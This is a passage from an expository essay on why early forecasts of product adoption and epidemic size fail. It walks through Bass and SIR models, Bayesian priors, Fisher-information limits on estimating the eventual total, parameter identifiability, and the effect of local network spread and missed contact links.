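Franses tested part of the remedy on Van den Bulte and Lilien's twelve series, holding back the last two observations of each. Adding last year's sales to Bass's regression reduced the squared error of one-step forecasts by a median of 27%. Two steps ahead, it increased the squared error by a median of 21%, and Bass's plain regression had the best average rank of the six methods. This isn't quite a fair test of the full model, because Franses kept the noise constant instead of scaling it with sales. It also provides little evidence about early forecasts, since only the last two observations were held back. Even so, an improvement that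 lasts only one period is little help in estimating the ceiling.

Other researchers have tried to improve the search for the best-fitting parameters. A genetic algorithm starts with many sets of parameters, keeps the ones that fit best, and combines and alters them over many rounds. *Evolutionary Estimation of Macro-Level Diffusion Models Using Genetic Algorithms* found that this gave estimates comparable to those from nonlinear least squares when the data included peak sales, and better forecasts in tests on real products. A genetic algorithm can help when an ordinary search gets stuck at a poor solution. But if the best-fitting curve has the wrong ceiling, finding that curve more reliably will not correct the forecast.

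### Borrowing from earlier products

Bayesian estimation brings in evidence from outside the series. The forecaster uses earlier products to form a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the new product has any sales. Multiplying the prior π by the likelihood L of the new data gives the posterior distribution:

$$\pi(p, \beta, N \mid \text{data}) \propto L(\text{data} \mid p, \beta, N)\;\pi(p, \beta, N) .$$

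Suppose data from earlier products give an estimate for β of about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the new product's first sales give 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is 0.44. It stays close to 0.4 because the earlier evidence has a quarter of the variance and so gets four times the weight. The prior limits how far one weak year can move the estimates early on, and it matters less as sales data accumulate.

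Some useful evidence is available before launch. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied the time between a product's development and its launch. Consumer durables with a longer gap tended to have a lower p and to take longer to reach peak sales. Including this gap in a Bayesian version of the Bass model significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life.

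Maier and Scherer applied the Bayesian approach to privately owned battery-electric cars in Germany, to help insurers plan for changes in motor claims. They centred the priors for p and β on about 0.003 and 0.25, based on published estimates for earlier products. They then updated these priors with quarterly registrations from mid-2020, when adoption had visibly sped up, to January 2026.

They couldn't estimate the ceiling, N, this way because their sampling algorithm performed poorly for it. They say this is probably because N is so hard to infer early in the process. They therefore fixed N at 41 million cars, assuming that most private cars will eventually be electric. Other values of N changed the initial forecasts, but made little difference to the forecasts up to 2040 once the model had been updated with the registrations. That makes sense, because the latest forecast puts the peak in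 new adoptions around 2056, and the ceiling has little influence on the curve as early as 2040. Forecasts up to 2040 may be all an insurer needs, but the 41 million is still an assumption that the registration data don't confirm.

The clearest gain was in the uncertainty intervals. When Maier and Scherer used nonlinear least squares instead, the 95% intervals were far too narrow and shifted drastically between a forecast based on three years of data and one based on the full series. The Bayesian intervals were wide at first and narrowed as data arrived, and two sets of priors led to similar forecasts by the end. Nobody can yet check these forecasts against the outcome. An outlier in the latest observation can still strongly affect the forecast, so Maier and Scherer advise forecasters who suspect one to wait for more data before updating.

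### Removing bias without adding information

The best objection to this approach is that a correction can make estimates right on average and still leave individual estimates badly wrong. Suppose a product's true ceiling is 10,000 and a method's estimates of it average 8,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000. Multiplying every estimate by 1.25 removes the bias, but it also raises the standard deviation to 3,750, and the typical (root-mean-square) error rises from about 3,600 to 3,750.

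Franses found something similar with a different bias. To forecast two years ahead with Bass's regression, forecasters normally put next year's expected total into the parabola and ignore the scatter around it. This makes the forecast slightly too high, because the parabola opens downwards and scatter therefore lowers average sales. Franses describes the bias as downward, but the algebra gives the opposite sign. Simulating thousands of noisy paths and averaging them removes the bias. In the twelve series, this correction increased the squared error by a median of 6%. The adjustments were small, so the result is only weak evidence against correcting forecasts over longer horizons.

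Better estimators might reduce both bias and scatter, and some of the methods above probably do. But if a product with a ceiling of 5,000 and one with a ceiling of 10,000 produce the same early sales, any formula gives the same estimate for both and is wrong about at least one. A prior can favour one of the two, but then the answer comes from earlier products rather than the new product's sales. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) attributes its Bass model's 47% average forecast error to adoption data that had not yet formed an S-shape. Baek and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error in estimating N, which shows how different two ceilings can be before early data reveal the difference.

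## The view that early data do not contain the answer

Suppose two products each start with 10 users and follow logistic curves with an early growth rate of 0.2 per day. One has a ceiling of 10,000 users and the other a ceiling of 100,000.

| Day | Users, ceiling 10,000 | Users, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 73 | 74 |
| 20 | 518 | 543 |
| 30 | 2,877 | 3,878 |
| 40 | 7,490 | 22,966 |
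| Eventually | 10,000 | 100,000 |

On day 20 the two products' totals differ by only 25 users, although one product will end up ten times as big as the other. A forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, and a rate just 1.2% lower would reduce the larger product's day-20 total to 518, the same as the smaller product's. If users recruit others at random, luck in the first few days typically changes the day-20 total by 150 or more in either direction, much more than the gap between the products.

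Baek and colleagues proved a theorem about how many adoptions or infections a forecaster must see before they can estimate N.

### How information about N builds up

The theorem uses a random version of the SIR model in which people become infected or recover one at a time. With S people susceptible and I active, the waiting time until the next event follows an exponential distribution with rate

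$$\left(\beta \frac{S}{N} + \gamma\right) I .$$

Each event is an infection with probability βS/(βS + γN), and otherwise a recovery. In a large population, this process stays close to the ordinary SIR equations. The forecaster sees the time and type of each of the first m events.

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when a parameter changes. If a somewhat different N would make the same data almost equally likely, the Fisher information about N is low. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below 1 divided by the Fisher information.

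The calculation is simplest for the logistic case, where nobody recovers. With i users so far, the next one arrives at rate

$$\lambda_i = \beta i \left(1 - \frac{i}{N}\right) .$$

N affects this rate only through the factor in brackets, which is still 0.99 when 1% of the eventual users have joined. The information that one waiting time carries about N is the square of the proportional change in λ per unit change in N:

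$$\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\frac{d\lambda_i}{dN}\right)^2 = \frac{i^2}{N^2 (N-i)^2} \approx \frac{i^2}{N^4} .$$

The 1,000th adoption is therefore roughly 10,000 times as informative about N as the 10th. Summing over the first m adoptions gives about m³/(3N⁴), so for any unbiased estimate of N,

$$E\left[\left(\frac{\hat N - N}{N}\right)^2\right] \gtrsim \frac{3N^2}{m^3} .$$

Baek and colleagues prove that the information is also of order m³/N⁴ in the SIR model, although the constant is different and m also counts recoveries. The relative squared error is therefore at least of order N²/m³, which stays large until m exceeds roughly N^(2/3). This threshold is about 460 events when N is 10,000 and 10,000 events when N is a million.

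The table shows what the exact sum implies for the product with a ceiling of 10,000. Each error is the smallest typical (root-mean-square) error that an unbiased estimate of N could have. The last column assumes that β must be estimated from the same data, which early on leaves only about a quarter of the information and so roughly doubles the error.

| Users so far | Day | Share of time to peak | Error in N, β known | Error in N, β estimated |
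|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 33% | 1,700% | 4,000% |
| 500 | 20 | 57% | 150% | 300% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 68% | 51% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 28 | 80% | 16% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 35 | 100% | 3% | 5% |

Once the smallest possible error starts to fall, it falls quickly, by a factor of about ten between day 20 and day 28, but by then the product is most of the way to its peak.

### Why two-thirds of the way to the peak

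Baek and colleagues conclude that forecasters can't hope to predict the final total until about two-thirds of the way to the peak in new infections or adoptions. This follows from exponential growth. A process that starts from one person and grows at rate r takes about (2/3) ln N / r units of time to reach N^(2/3) people, and about ln N / r to reach any fixed share of N, such as the half at which logistic growth is fastest. The ratio of the two times approaches two-thirds as N grows.

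For a finite N, the fraction can differ. The example, which starts with ten users instead of one, passes N^(2/3) on day 19, 56% of the way to its peak. Passing that threshold means only that the smallest possible error is no longer much larger than N, so an estimate can still be poor.

For products, the two-thirds result requires adoption to be driven mainly by imitation, a condition Baek and colleagues state in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. When some people adopt on their own, the product reaches N^(2/3) users sooner. If β/p grows like the square root of N, the time to reach that threshold tends to a third of the time to the peak as N grows. If β/p grows no faster than the cube root of N, that fraction tends to zero.

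### Why β and γ are easier

Every infection, including the first, gives information about β. Baek and colleagues use the same simple moment estimates of β and γ as in the three-day epidemic, with S/N set to 1. The squared relative errors of these estimates shrink in proportion to (log m)/m, regardless of N. After 100 infections, chance alone leaves an error of about 10% in β, whereas the product's forecaster, with 100 users, had an error of at least 1,700% in N.

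This guarantee holds only if β exceeds γ, enough people are active at the start that the outbreak does not die out by chance, and there are few enough events (m² no larger than about N) that nearly everyone remains susceptible.

Most of the assumptions behind the bound on N favour the forecaster. The bound assumes that the rates are constant, people mix homogeneously, the forecaster sees every event at its exact time, and β and γ are known in advance. A forecaster who has only weekly totals, with some cases unrecorded, and doesn't know β should expect to do worse.

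But the bound covers only unbiased estimators. A forecaster who always answered "10,000" would have zero variance and would be right about the smaller product. Baek and colleagues point this out and conclude that a useful early forecast needs either an informative bias towards plausible values of N or data from outside the series.

### Tests on products, flu seasons and COVID-19

Real series don't follow the model exactly, so Baek and colleagues tested whether the limit holds in practice. They used weekly review counts for 100 randomly chosen Amazon electronics products as a proxy for sales, and fitted the Bass model to increasingly long parts of each series. They fitted the SIR model in the same way to 100 American flu seasons, from ten regions between 2010 and 2019. In both datasets the average squared error in N stayed above the theoretical bound, and it fell roughly in proportion to the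 bound as the errors became small.

Nobody knows the real N, so this test used the model's own estimate from the complete series as the "true" value. The result therefore shows how slowly the estimates converge, but not whether they converge to the correct value. The flu data also did not include recoveries, so Baek and colleagues simulated them from the model with γ fixed at 0.24 per week.

The flu forecasts of peak height are easier to interpret, because the peak is visible afterwards:

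- Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 50%.
- At the peak itself, about 40% still were, and the errors dropped sharply only after that.
- With N fixed at its final estimate, almost 90% of the forecasts were within 50% by the two-thirds point.

This is fairly good evidence that not knowing N is the main limit on the forecast, though somewhat weaker than it looks. Peak height is proportional to N in the SIR model, so supplying N also supplies much of the answer.

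The COVID-19 test used daily counts from March to May 2020 for regions within American states, typically about seven per state. Baek and colleagues forecast each region's cumulative infections by 21 May and its highest daily count, for regions that had peaked by then. A version that took N from later data had consistently low errors, even when it estimated everything else from only the earliest case counts. Maximum likelihood, which estimated N from the data so far, did poorly until close to 21 May. Early on, a version that used N from regions already past their peak did much better than maximum likelihood. Here too, the N from later data partly contains the total being forecast, but the version that used N from other regions did not have this advantage.

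### Unique in theory, undetermined in practice

Precise enough data would separate the two products. The models' parameters are structurally identifiable, which means that perfect, noise-free data would determine them uniquely. Baek and colleagues prove that if two SIR models produce exactly the same number of active people over any interval from the start, however short, then all their parameters and starting values are the same. They prove the same for the Bass model. A short interval is enough because the curves are so smooth that any piece of one determines the rest.

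Parameters are practically identifiable if the available data, though noisy and limited, determine them closely enough to be useful. On day 10 the two products differ by less than half a user. With perfectly precise data, that difference would be enough to tell the products apart, but users are counted in whole numbers.

Practical identifiability can fail even after an outbreak has ended. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model when fitting epidemic incidence*, prove that for any R0 above 1 there is an SIR curve with the same total, mean date and standard deviation as a given outbreak. Their proof starts with the curve of new cases for any chosen R0. Stretching the time axis, which amounts to changing the infectious period, gives the right standard deviation. Shifting the curve gives the right mean date, and rescaling its height gives the right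 total.

A curve can match those three numbers and still fit badly, as Shayak and colleagues warn, so the theorem alone doesn't show that fitting fails. Their least-squares fits are more worrying. They fitted the SIR model to 84 days of Omicron cases in New York City, from late November 2021 to February 2022, and found two solutions that are almost impossible to tell apart on a chart:

| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
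|---|---|---|
| Average infectious period | 2.9 days | 25.6 days |
| R0 | about 1.5 | about 5.5 |
| Effective population N | 1,709,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Final reach | 59% | over 99% |
| Total recorded cases | about 1.00 million | about 1.04 million |
| Early growth rate (per day) | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Late rate of decline (per day) | 0.130 | 0.038 |
| Error relative to the data | 6.4% | 5.9% |

Infectious periods between these two fitted the data about equally well. Only the early growth rate stayed nearly the same across these fits, so a longer infectious period went with a higher R0. London's data gave a similar pair, with infectious periods of 1.9 and 29.1 days.

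The two New York fits match on the total because the data cover the whole wave, but they imply very different effects from an intervention. In the first fit, halving β at the start would have prevented the epidemic, since R0 would have dropped to about 0.75. In the second, R0 would still have been about 2.75 and the final reach about 92%.

Shayak and colleagues also show that the end of an epidemic provides the information missing from early data. If an epidemic follows the SIR model exactly, the ratio of its final rate of decline to its initial growth rate determines R0 uniquely. But the final decline comes too late for a forecast, and even then it is hard to estimate R0 from it. For the same variant, this method gave an R0 of about 3.5 in New York and 8.1 in London. Noise could explain the gap, but the SIR model also may not describe the tail of either outbreak.

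More detailed models don't remove the ambiguity. A model with 30 population groups has 900 reproduction numbers between pairs of groups, and Shayak and colleagues show that the family of parameter sets matching the same three statistics grows with that number. *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models* reports that Roosa and Chowell compared increasingly complex epidemic models and found that R0 remained identifiable but became more uncertain as they added parameters.

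### When even perfect data are not enough

Structural identifiability can fail too, depending on which quantities the forecaster treats as unknown. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, study an SIR model in which the authorities record only a fraction p of infections and a fraction π of the population is immune from the start. (This p has nothing to do with the Bass model's coefficient of innovation.) They prove that two sets of parameters give identical curves of reported cases whenever the sets agree on both

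$$\frac{\beta}{p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta(1 - \pi) ,$$

and start with the same number of reported cases. There are three unknowns and only two combinations of them in the data, so no series of reported cases can separate them, however long or precise it is.

In their main example R0 is 1.9, the authorities record 40% of infections and 30% of people are immune. A forecaster who assumed that nobody was immune would get exactly the same curve from an R0 of 1.33 and a recorded share of 28%. (Bergström and colleagues give 1.14 and 24% for this case, but those values don't satisfy their second condition.)

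Both versions give the same forecast of reported cases, because they have the same effective reproduction number, 1.33, and the same effective population, N = p(1 − π)n, which is 28% of the census population n. They differ in the number of actual infections, about 32% of the population in one and 45% in the other, and in the predicted effect of any measure that changes β, p or immunity.

So a forecaster of recorded cases does not need to separate these three parameters, as long as the recorded share stays constant. The forecaster still has to estimate N, which remains a problem of practical identifiability. Bergström and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the whole epidemic has been observed. They estimate the "initial" growth rate from data up to the point where 7.5% of the population are reported cases, in an epidemic that ends at about 13%. Under these conditions, a pre-outbreak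 immunity survey of 1,000 people was enough to recover R0 in simulations, with an average estimate of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

### What becomes known when

Different quantities become clear at different times during an epidemic. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured this with a Bayesian method. They simulated noisy daily counts from a known SIR epidemic and computed how much the data raised the probability of each quantity's true value, starting from wide uniform priors for β, γ and the share of people initially susceptible.

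On this view, a researcher learns different things in each of three phases. While cases grow exponentially, the researcher quickly learns the growth rate, but many combinations of parameters produce that rate. As growth slows, the height and timing of the peak become clearer. The recovery rate becomes clear only during the decline, and knowing it helps to distinguish between the remaining combinations.

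By the peak, the true values of the growth rate, peak height and peak date were on average more than 20 times as probable as under the priors. R0 and the final reach were much harder to learn, barely easier than the parameters they depend on, and β was the hardest of all.

Case and colleagues then tested whether early data are uninformative only because there are fewer of them. They kept the number of observations constant and spread them over windows of different lengths. Windows that ended before the peak were still the least informative about β and R0, and increasing the observations from 10 to 40 within such a window helped little. An authority that tested four times as often in the first weeks would estimate the growth rate more precisely, but it would already know that rate quite well.

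Milder outbreaks were also harder to learn from, even though they took longer to peak and so provided more days of data. When Case and colleagues varied the true parameters, in a quarter of the scenarios the estimates made with data up to the day after the peak were, on average, slightly further from the true susceptible share than the prior had been. This is a problem for forecasting an epidemic that control measures are already slowing.

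The finding about peaks looks more optimistic than the flu test, in which 40% of forecasts still missed the peak height badly when the peak arrived. This is probably because Case and colleagues generated their data from the model itself and assumed that the researcher knew the testing rate. Also, an accurate estimate of a peak has little value as a forecast if it comes by the time the peak happens.

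### Can missing information explain errors in one direction?

An unbiased estimate is right on average, so the theorem predicts errors that are large but cancel out over many products or epidemics. Marketing researchers found that estimated ceilings were too low much more often than this would imply, which the theorem, taken literally, can't explain.

Uninformative early data can lead to ceiling estimates that are mostly too low if forecasters discard absurd ceilings, as they probably do with Bass's regression. Early data are better suited to estimating 1/N than the ceiling N itself, because 1/N sets how quickly the growth rate falls, and errors in 1/N are roughly symmetrical. Suppose a product's true ceiling is 10,000 users, and a forecaster has data only up to the first 500 and has to estimate β as well. The standard error of 1/N is then about three times its true value. In about 37% of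 cases the estimate of 1/N would be negative, which means that the growth rate seems to be rising and the fitted model has no ceiling. The estimated ceiling would be too low in 50% of cases, and finite but too high in only 13%. If the forecaster discards the cases with no ceiling, nearly four in five of the remaining estimates are too low, and their median is about 4,100.

This rough calculation, based on a normal approximation, suggests that bias and missing information are more closely related than they seem. If so, the tendency to forecast early saturation should fade quickly as the series approaches its peak.

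Other one-sided errors do not come from a shortage of data. In *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, Trejo and Hengartner (2022) consider a forecaster who fits an SIR model to reported cases and uses the full census population as N. Early on, this does not harm the estimate of β because nearly everyone is still susceptible. Later, the forecaster overestimates how many people remain susceptible and has to lower β to fit the slower growth in cases. If the authorities record half of all infections, then when half the population has been infected, the forecaster thinks 75% are still susceptible instead of 50% and estimates β a third too low. More data make this error worse, whereas the information view implies that more data should reduce it.

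The view is also harder to defend for mass markets. If the earlier hypothetical product, with p = 0.02 and β = 0.4 per year, had ten million eventual buyers instead of 10,000, it would pass N^(2/3), about 46,000 buyers, within three months. Having to estimate p and β as well would delay a usable estimate of N, but by a rough calculation only into the second year, well before sales peaked in year seven. With millions of buyers, the chance timing of individual purchases almost averages out. If early forecasts for such products still fail, as they often seem to, either the forecaster has only a handful of annual totals or sales depart from the Bass curve for reasons that the theorem leaves out, such as recessions, price cuts or a growing market.

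A forecaster can't always tell from the uncertainty interval whether the early data are enough to estimate N. If they aren't, a reliable interval would be very wide, and the forecaster would know not to rely on the forecast. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) tested intervals from the bootstrap, a method that refits a model to many simulated versions of the data. With short fitting windows and noisy data, the intervals could be fairly narrow and still miss the true value, even though the model was correct. A narrow interval is even less reassuring when the model is wrong, because the data may give a precise estimate of N under equations that don't describe how people actually meet.

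## The view that the model is wrong about who meets whom

Under homogeneous mixing, an infected person in Lyon would be as likely to meet someone from Marseille as the person next door, so the SIR model predicts exponential growth as long as nearly everyone in the whole population is susceptible. Real contacts are mostly local. People infect relatives, colleagues and neighbours, who tend to know one another, so after a few rounds of infection many of a newly infected person's contacts have already had the disease. Only people near the edge of the affected area still meet mostly susceptible people.

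Suppose a disease spreads outwards across flat country at a constant speed. After t weeks it has covered a circle with a radius proportional to t. The total number of people infected is proportional to the circle's area, t², and the number of new cases each week to the length of its edge, t. This is polynomial growth, in which the total is proportional to a power of time, t^m. Its relative growth rate is m/t, which falls from the start, even while almost the whole population is still susceptible. In an SIR model with constant parameters, the relative growth rate falls only because the population as a whole is running out of susceptible people. A forecaster who fits such a model to local spread will therefore tend to mistake a local shortage of susceptible people for a shortage across the whole population.

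### One series, two opposite errors

Suppose the total after t weeks is 10t². It is then increasing by 20t per week, so the growth rate is 20t divided by 10t², or 2/t. The rate falls from 0.4 per week at week 5, when the total is 250, to 0.2 at week 10, when the total is 1,000.

A forecaster at week 10 fits a logistic model, in which the growth rate is β(1 − I/N), by matching these two rates:

$$\beta\left(1 - \frac{250}{N}\right) = 0.4, \qquad \beta\left(1 - \frac{1000}{N}\right) = 0.2 .$$

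Dividing the first equation by the second gives N − 250 = 2(N − 1,000), so N is 1,750 and β is about 0.47. A second forecaster is sure that N is in the millions. With so many people still susceptible, the logistic model predicts a constant growth rate for a long time, so this forecaster projects the latest rate, 0.2.

| Week | True total | Logistic forecast, N = 1,750 | Latest rate, very large N |
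|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 1,440 | 1,351 | 1,492 |
| 15 | 2,250 | 1,631 | 2,718 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 1,738 | 7,389 |
| 30 | 9,000 | 1,750 | 54,598 |

At week 20, the first forecast is less than half the true total and the second is almost double it. Both forecasters used the same data, which had no noise and no missing cases. The first forecast saturates too early and the second overshoots because the forecasters held different things fixed.

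Waiting for more data doesn't help the first forecaster. Matching the growth rates at weeks 10 and 20 gives a ceiling of 7,000, and matching those at weeks 20 and 40 gives 28,000. The ceiling is always 1.75 times the current total. If the total grows as t^m, matching the rates at some date and at half that date gives a ceiling of 2 − 2^(−m) times the current total. This is always less than twice the current total, so the fitted curve is always past its halfway point.

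This resembles the drift that Van den Bulte and Lilien found in marketing data. In the 10t² example, a 10% larger total goes with a ceiling 10% higher and a β about 5% lower. Their average changes were in the same directions but differed in size, with a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 10%. Local spread could therefore explain some of the drift, though they also produced drift by simulating a biased estimator.

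### An SIR model fitted to local spread

The 10t² example uses a very simple fit to an idealised curve. Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error*. They simulated spread through local networks, used GMM to fit an SIR model to the first quarter of each run, and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

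The simulated population had 4,000 people in an abstract space, most of them on a regular grid, with each person linked to everyone within a short distance. One network had two dimensions, like a map, and about six links per person. The other had four dimensions and about ten links per person. With more dimensions, the edge of the affected area grows faster, so the spread accelerates more. Each run began with one active person. Active people had a fixed chance of passing on whatever was spreading to each neighbour, and they stopped being active after one period. That chance was 2.5 divided by the average number of links, which made R0 equal to 2.5.

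The runs lasted for twice the network's diameter, the number of steps between the two people furthest apart. They were 38 periods long in four dimensions, with a fitting window of the first nine or ten, and 184 periods long in two dimensions, with a window of the first 46.

For each period in the window, Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculated the gap between the simulated and modelled numbers of active people, and did the same for recovered people. They chose the β and γ that minimised the average squared gap. They treat the gaps as moment conditions, but square each one before averaging, so positive and negative errors can't cancel out. Because every gap has equal weight, the method amounts to least squares on the active and recovered curves.

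The fit had advantages that real forecasters lack. The counts of active and recovered people were complete, the chance of transmission never changed, and N was fixed at its true value of 4,000. The errors therefore can't come from not knowing N, which is the main problem according to the information view.

| Network | Typical error in the fitting window | Typical error in the next window of equal length | Average estimate of R0 |
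|---|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions | 11 people | 429 people | 1.46 |
| Four dimensions, about 200 random links added | 12 | 354 | 1.52 |
| Two dimensions | 62 | 1,235 | 1.10 |
| Two dimensions, about 20 random links added | 101 | 1,243 | 1.21 |

(Chandrasekhar and colleagues don't label the errors in the first two rows by network. They are almost certainly for four dimensions, because the errors for the two-dimensional network are much larger.)

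In four dimensions the model fitted the window very well, with a typical error of 11 people out of 4,000. In the next window the error was 38 times as large, more than a tenth of the population. This one forecast had all three of the usual failures: it first ran above the simulated spread, then levelled off while the spread continued, and ended with too low a total.

The low estimate of R0 probably explains the last two. After the first active person, people share many neighbours with whoever passed the thing on to them, so they reach fewer new people than the true R0 implies, and growth slows while most of the population is still susceptible. With N fixed, an SIR curve can slow that early only if R0 is low. The number of active people peaks once 60% of the population has been reached if R0 is 2.5, but at 32% if R0 is 1.46. By the final-reach equation, the low R0 also lowers the final reach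 from 89% to 56%. The overshoot comes first because the fitted curve is still growing almost exponentially when the window ends, while the simulated spread is growing more slowly.

In two dimensions the model failed even in sample. The fitted curve completed a whole S-shape and levelled off far below the simulated total, as expected with an R0 of 1.10, which implies a final reach of about 18%. A forecaster would probably have noticed the poor fit and distrusted the model. The four-dimensional case is more dangerous because the model still fits the past data well, even though the spread is local enough to ruin the forecast.

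Random links bring a population closer to homogeneous mixing. Adding about 200 of them, around 1% of all links, reduced the forecast error in four dimensions from 429 to 354. In two dimensions, adding about 200 let the model match the data much more closely, while adding 20 made almost no difference to the forecast error.

### The same test on a travel network

Chandrasekhar and colleagues repeated the exercise on a network built from mobile-phone data, which recorded trips on 1 March 2020 between census tracts (areas of about 4,000 residents each) in California, Nevada and a small part of Arizona. They linked two tracts if the average flow between them was more than six trips. They still simulated the epidemics, treating each tract as one "person".

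| Links between tracts | Typical error in the fitting window | Typical error in the next window |
|---|---|---|
| More than six trips | 203 tracts | 1,953 tracts |
| More than six trips, plus random links (0.1 per tract on average) | 222 | 1,390 |
| More than five trips | 452 | 1,321 |
| More than six trips, plus random links (about three per tract on average) | 701 | 1,095 |

The random links raise the average number of links per tract from 13.0 to 13.1 in the second row and to 16.2 in the fourth. Going down the table, the fit gets steadily worse and the forecast steadily better, so ranking the four cases by in-sample fit would reverse their order by forecast accuracy. The extra links probably cause this pattern by speeding up the spread. More of the epidemic then falls inside the window, which makes the counts and errors there larger and leaves less to forecast afterwards.

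The model fitted to the first network predicted too many infections, and the one fitted to the third predicted too few. As in the 10t² example, local spread makes an SIR forecast unreliable, but the error can go in either direction.

These tests lack a control, because Chandrasekhar and colleagues did not fit the model to simulated spread under homogeneous mixing, where luck in the first few periods would also cause some error. Some runs died out almost at once and gave estimates of R0 near zero, which pulls down the averages. But most of the other estimates were also below 2.5, and luck is a poor explanation for the two-dimensional results, which used 46 periods of data. The model's wrong assumption about mixing is probably the main cause of the errors, but these results don't show how much of the 429 it accounts for.

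### Forecasting with a map of contacts

An obvious remedy is to map who meets whom and simulate the spread on that network instead of assuming homogeneous mixing. Chandrasekhar and colleagues mainly argue that this can fail badly if the map is missing even a few links.

Maps of who meets whom nearly always lack some contacts. Surveys often limit how many friends people can name. Phone data leave out people without a phone, and researchers usually drop pairs of places with little traffic between them. A study of a social media platform can miss in-person conversations. Even a perfect map may be out of date by the time the spread reaches a given person.

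To see why a few missed links matter, suppose the spread along the mapped links again follows 10t², and one in every thousand newly reached people passes the thing on through a missed link to someone in an untouched area. Each time this happens, a new outbreak starts there, follows the same curve from its own starting date, and seeds further outbreaks in the same way. If untouched areas never run out, the true total is 1,000(cosh(0.141t) − 1), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine.

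| Week | Forecast from the mapped links | True total | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 261 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,178 | 15% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 7,489 | 47% |
| 30 | 9,000 | 33,803 | 73% |

A forecaster could easily dismiss the gap at week 5 as noise. The gap widens because the first outbreak keeps seeding others, each surrounded by people who are still susceptible.

Even a short missed link has this effect if it leads somewhere the spread would not otherwise have reached yet. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Chandrasekhar and colleagues write that missed links raise the power of t in the growth curve but do not make the curve exponential. In this example, this holds for any fixed number of rounds of seeding. With all rounds included, growth eventually becomes exponential, at about 0.14 per week, until untouched areas run out.

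### The theorem

The general result covers a sequence of ever larger networks. The forecaster knows the starting person, the chance of transmission, and every link except a small share that tends to zero as the population grows. If diffusion used only the known links, the expected number of people reached after T periods would be of order T^(q+1), with q above 1, and the number newly reached per period would be of order T^q.

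Let ε be the average number of people whom a newly active person reaches through missed links. In outline, the people reached in period s start about εs^q outbreaks elsewhere, and each of these has T − s periods to grow. The first round of new outbreaks therefore adds

$$\varepsilon \sum_{s=0}^{T} s^{q} (T - s)^{q+1} \approx c\,\varepsilon\, T^{2q+2} ,$$

where c depends only on q. Comparing this with the T^(q+1) people reached through mapped links gives

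$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{true expected total}} \lesssim \frac{1}{1 + c\,\varepsilon\, T^{q+1}} .$$

Chandrasekhar and colleagues assume that εT^q is greater than 1, which roughly means that the people newly reached at time T start at least one outbreak elsewhere. Then εT^(q+1) is greater than T, and the ratio tends to zero as the population and the forecast horizon grow. This is what they mean by a forecast of a lower order of magnitude than the truth. The claim is about the limit, so the forecast need not be ten times too low in any particular city.

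The missed links can be so sparse that people have fewer than one each on average, too few to join up into one large hidden network. They can also be confined to a small part of the population around each person, less than 0.1% in an example the size of California.

### Why R0 still comes out right

In this setting, R0 is the chance of transmission along a link multiplied by the average number of links. In the four-dimensional network, including the missed links raises the average number of links from 10.16 to 10.26, so leaving them out lowers R0 by about 1%.

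The chance of passing the thing on is also easy to estimate if one knows who became active and when. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest taking only the susceptible people with exactly one active neighbour and using the share who become active in the next period as the estimate. An accurate R0 doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because R0 measures how many people someone reaches, not whether those people live in untouched areas.

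This doesn't contradict the low R0 estimates from the SIR fits. Those fits used only total counts, while this method uses the network and each person's history.

### How large the errors are in practice

To measure the effect in finite populations, Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated spread on the two artificial networks with and without about 200 random missed links. They ran each version 2,500 times and compared the average totals:

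| Network | Missed links as a share of mapped links | Largest underestimate | Period when it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions | 1% | 22% | 13 |
| Two dimensions | 1.7% | 83% | 28 |
| Two dimensions, about 20 missed links | 0.2% | 35% | 46 |

Missed links harm the forecast more in two dimensions than in four because they shorten the paths between people more. In two dimensions, 200 random links cut the average distance between two people from about 32 steps to about 10. In four dimensions, the average distance fell only from 7.5 to 6.

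The underestimates are temporary. Once the spread on the full network has reached most of the people it can reach, the spread on the mapped network catches up, and its total ends up only slightly lower. Missed links therefore make the forecast too slow but barely change how many people are eventually reached, so they can't explain why so many forecasts level off permanently at too low a total.

The forecaster could estimate how many links are missing and correct for them, but this takes a very large survey. In one example, a city of a million people has so few missed links that a perfect survey of 13,800 people, covering every pair among them, would find only half a missed link on average. In another, even a survey of 68,000 people would be too small for a reliable estimate. A forecaster who already knows the pattern of missing links can average over it, but an approximate correction may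 not help, because such small errors matter so much.

Mass testing is only a partial solution, since a newly seeded area has few cases to detect. The March version included the claim that tests can't find a larger share of affected areas than of infected people, which can't be true in general because an area with several cases is easier to detect than a single case. The June version has a weaker result, for tests that find only a very small share of infections.

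### A slightly different starting point

Small mistakes about where the spread began also matter, even with a perfect map of who meets whom. Suppose the spread could have started with either of two people who are a few contacts apart. One may be closer to a link to a distant area, so a spread that starts there may reach that area earlier, or reach it when it would otherwise have missed it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that, for a substantial share of nearby starting points, the two sets of people reached differ by a fraction that does not shrink to zero as the population grows.

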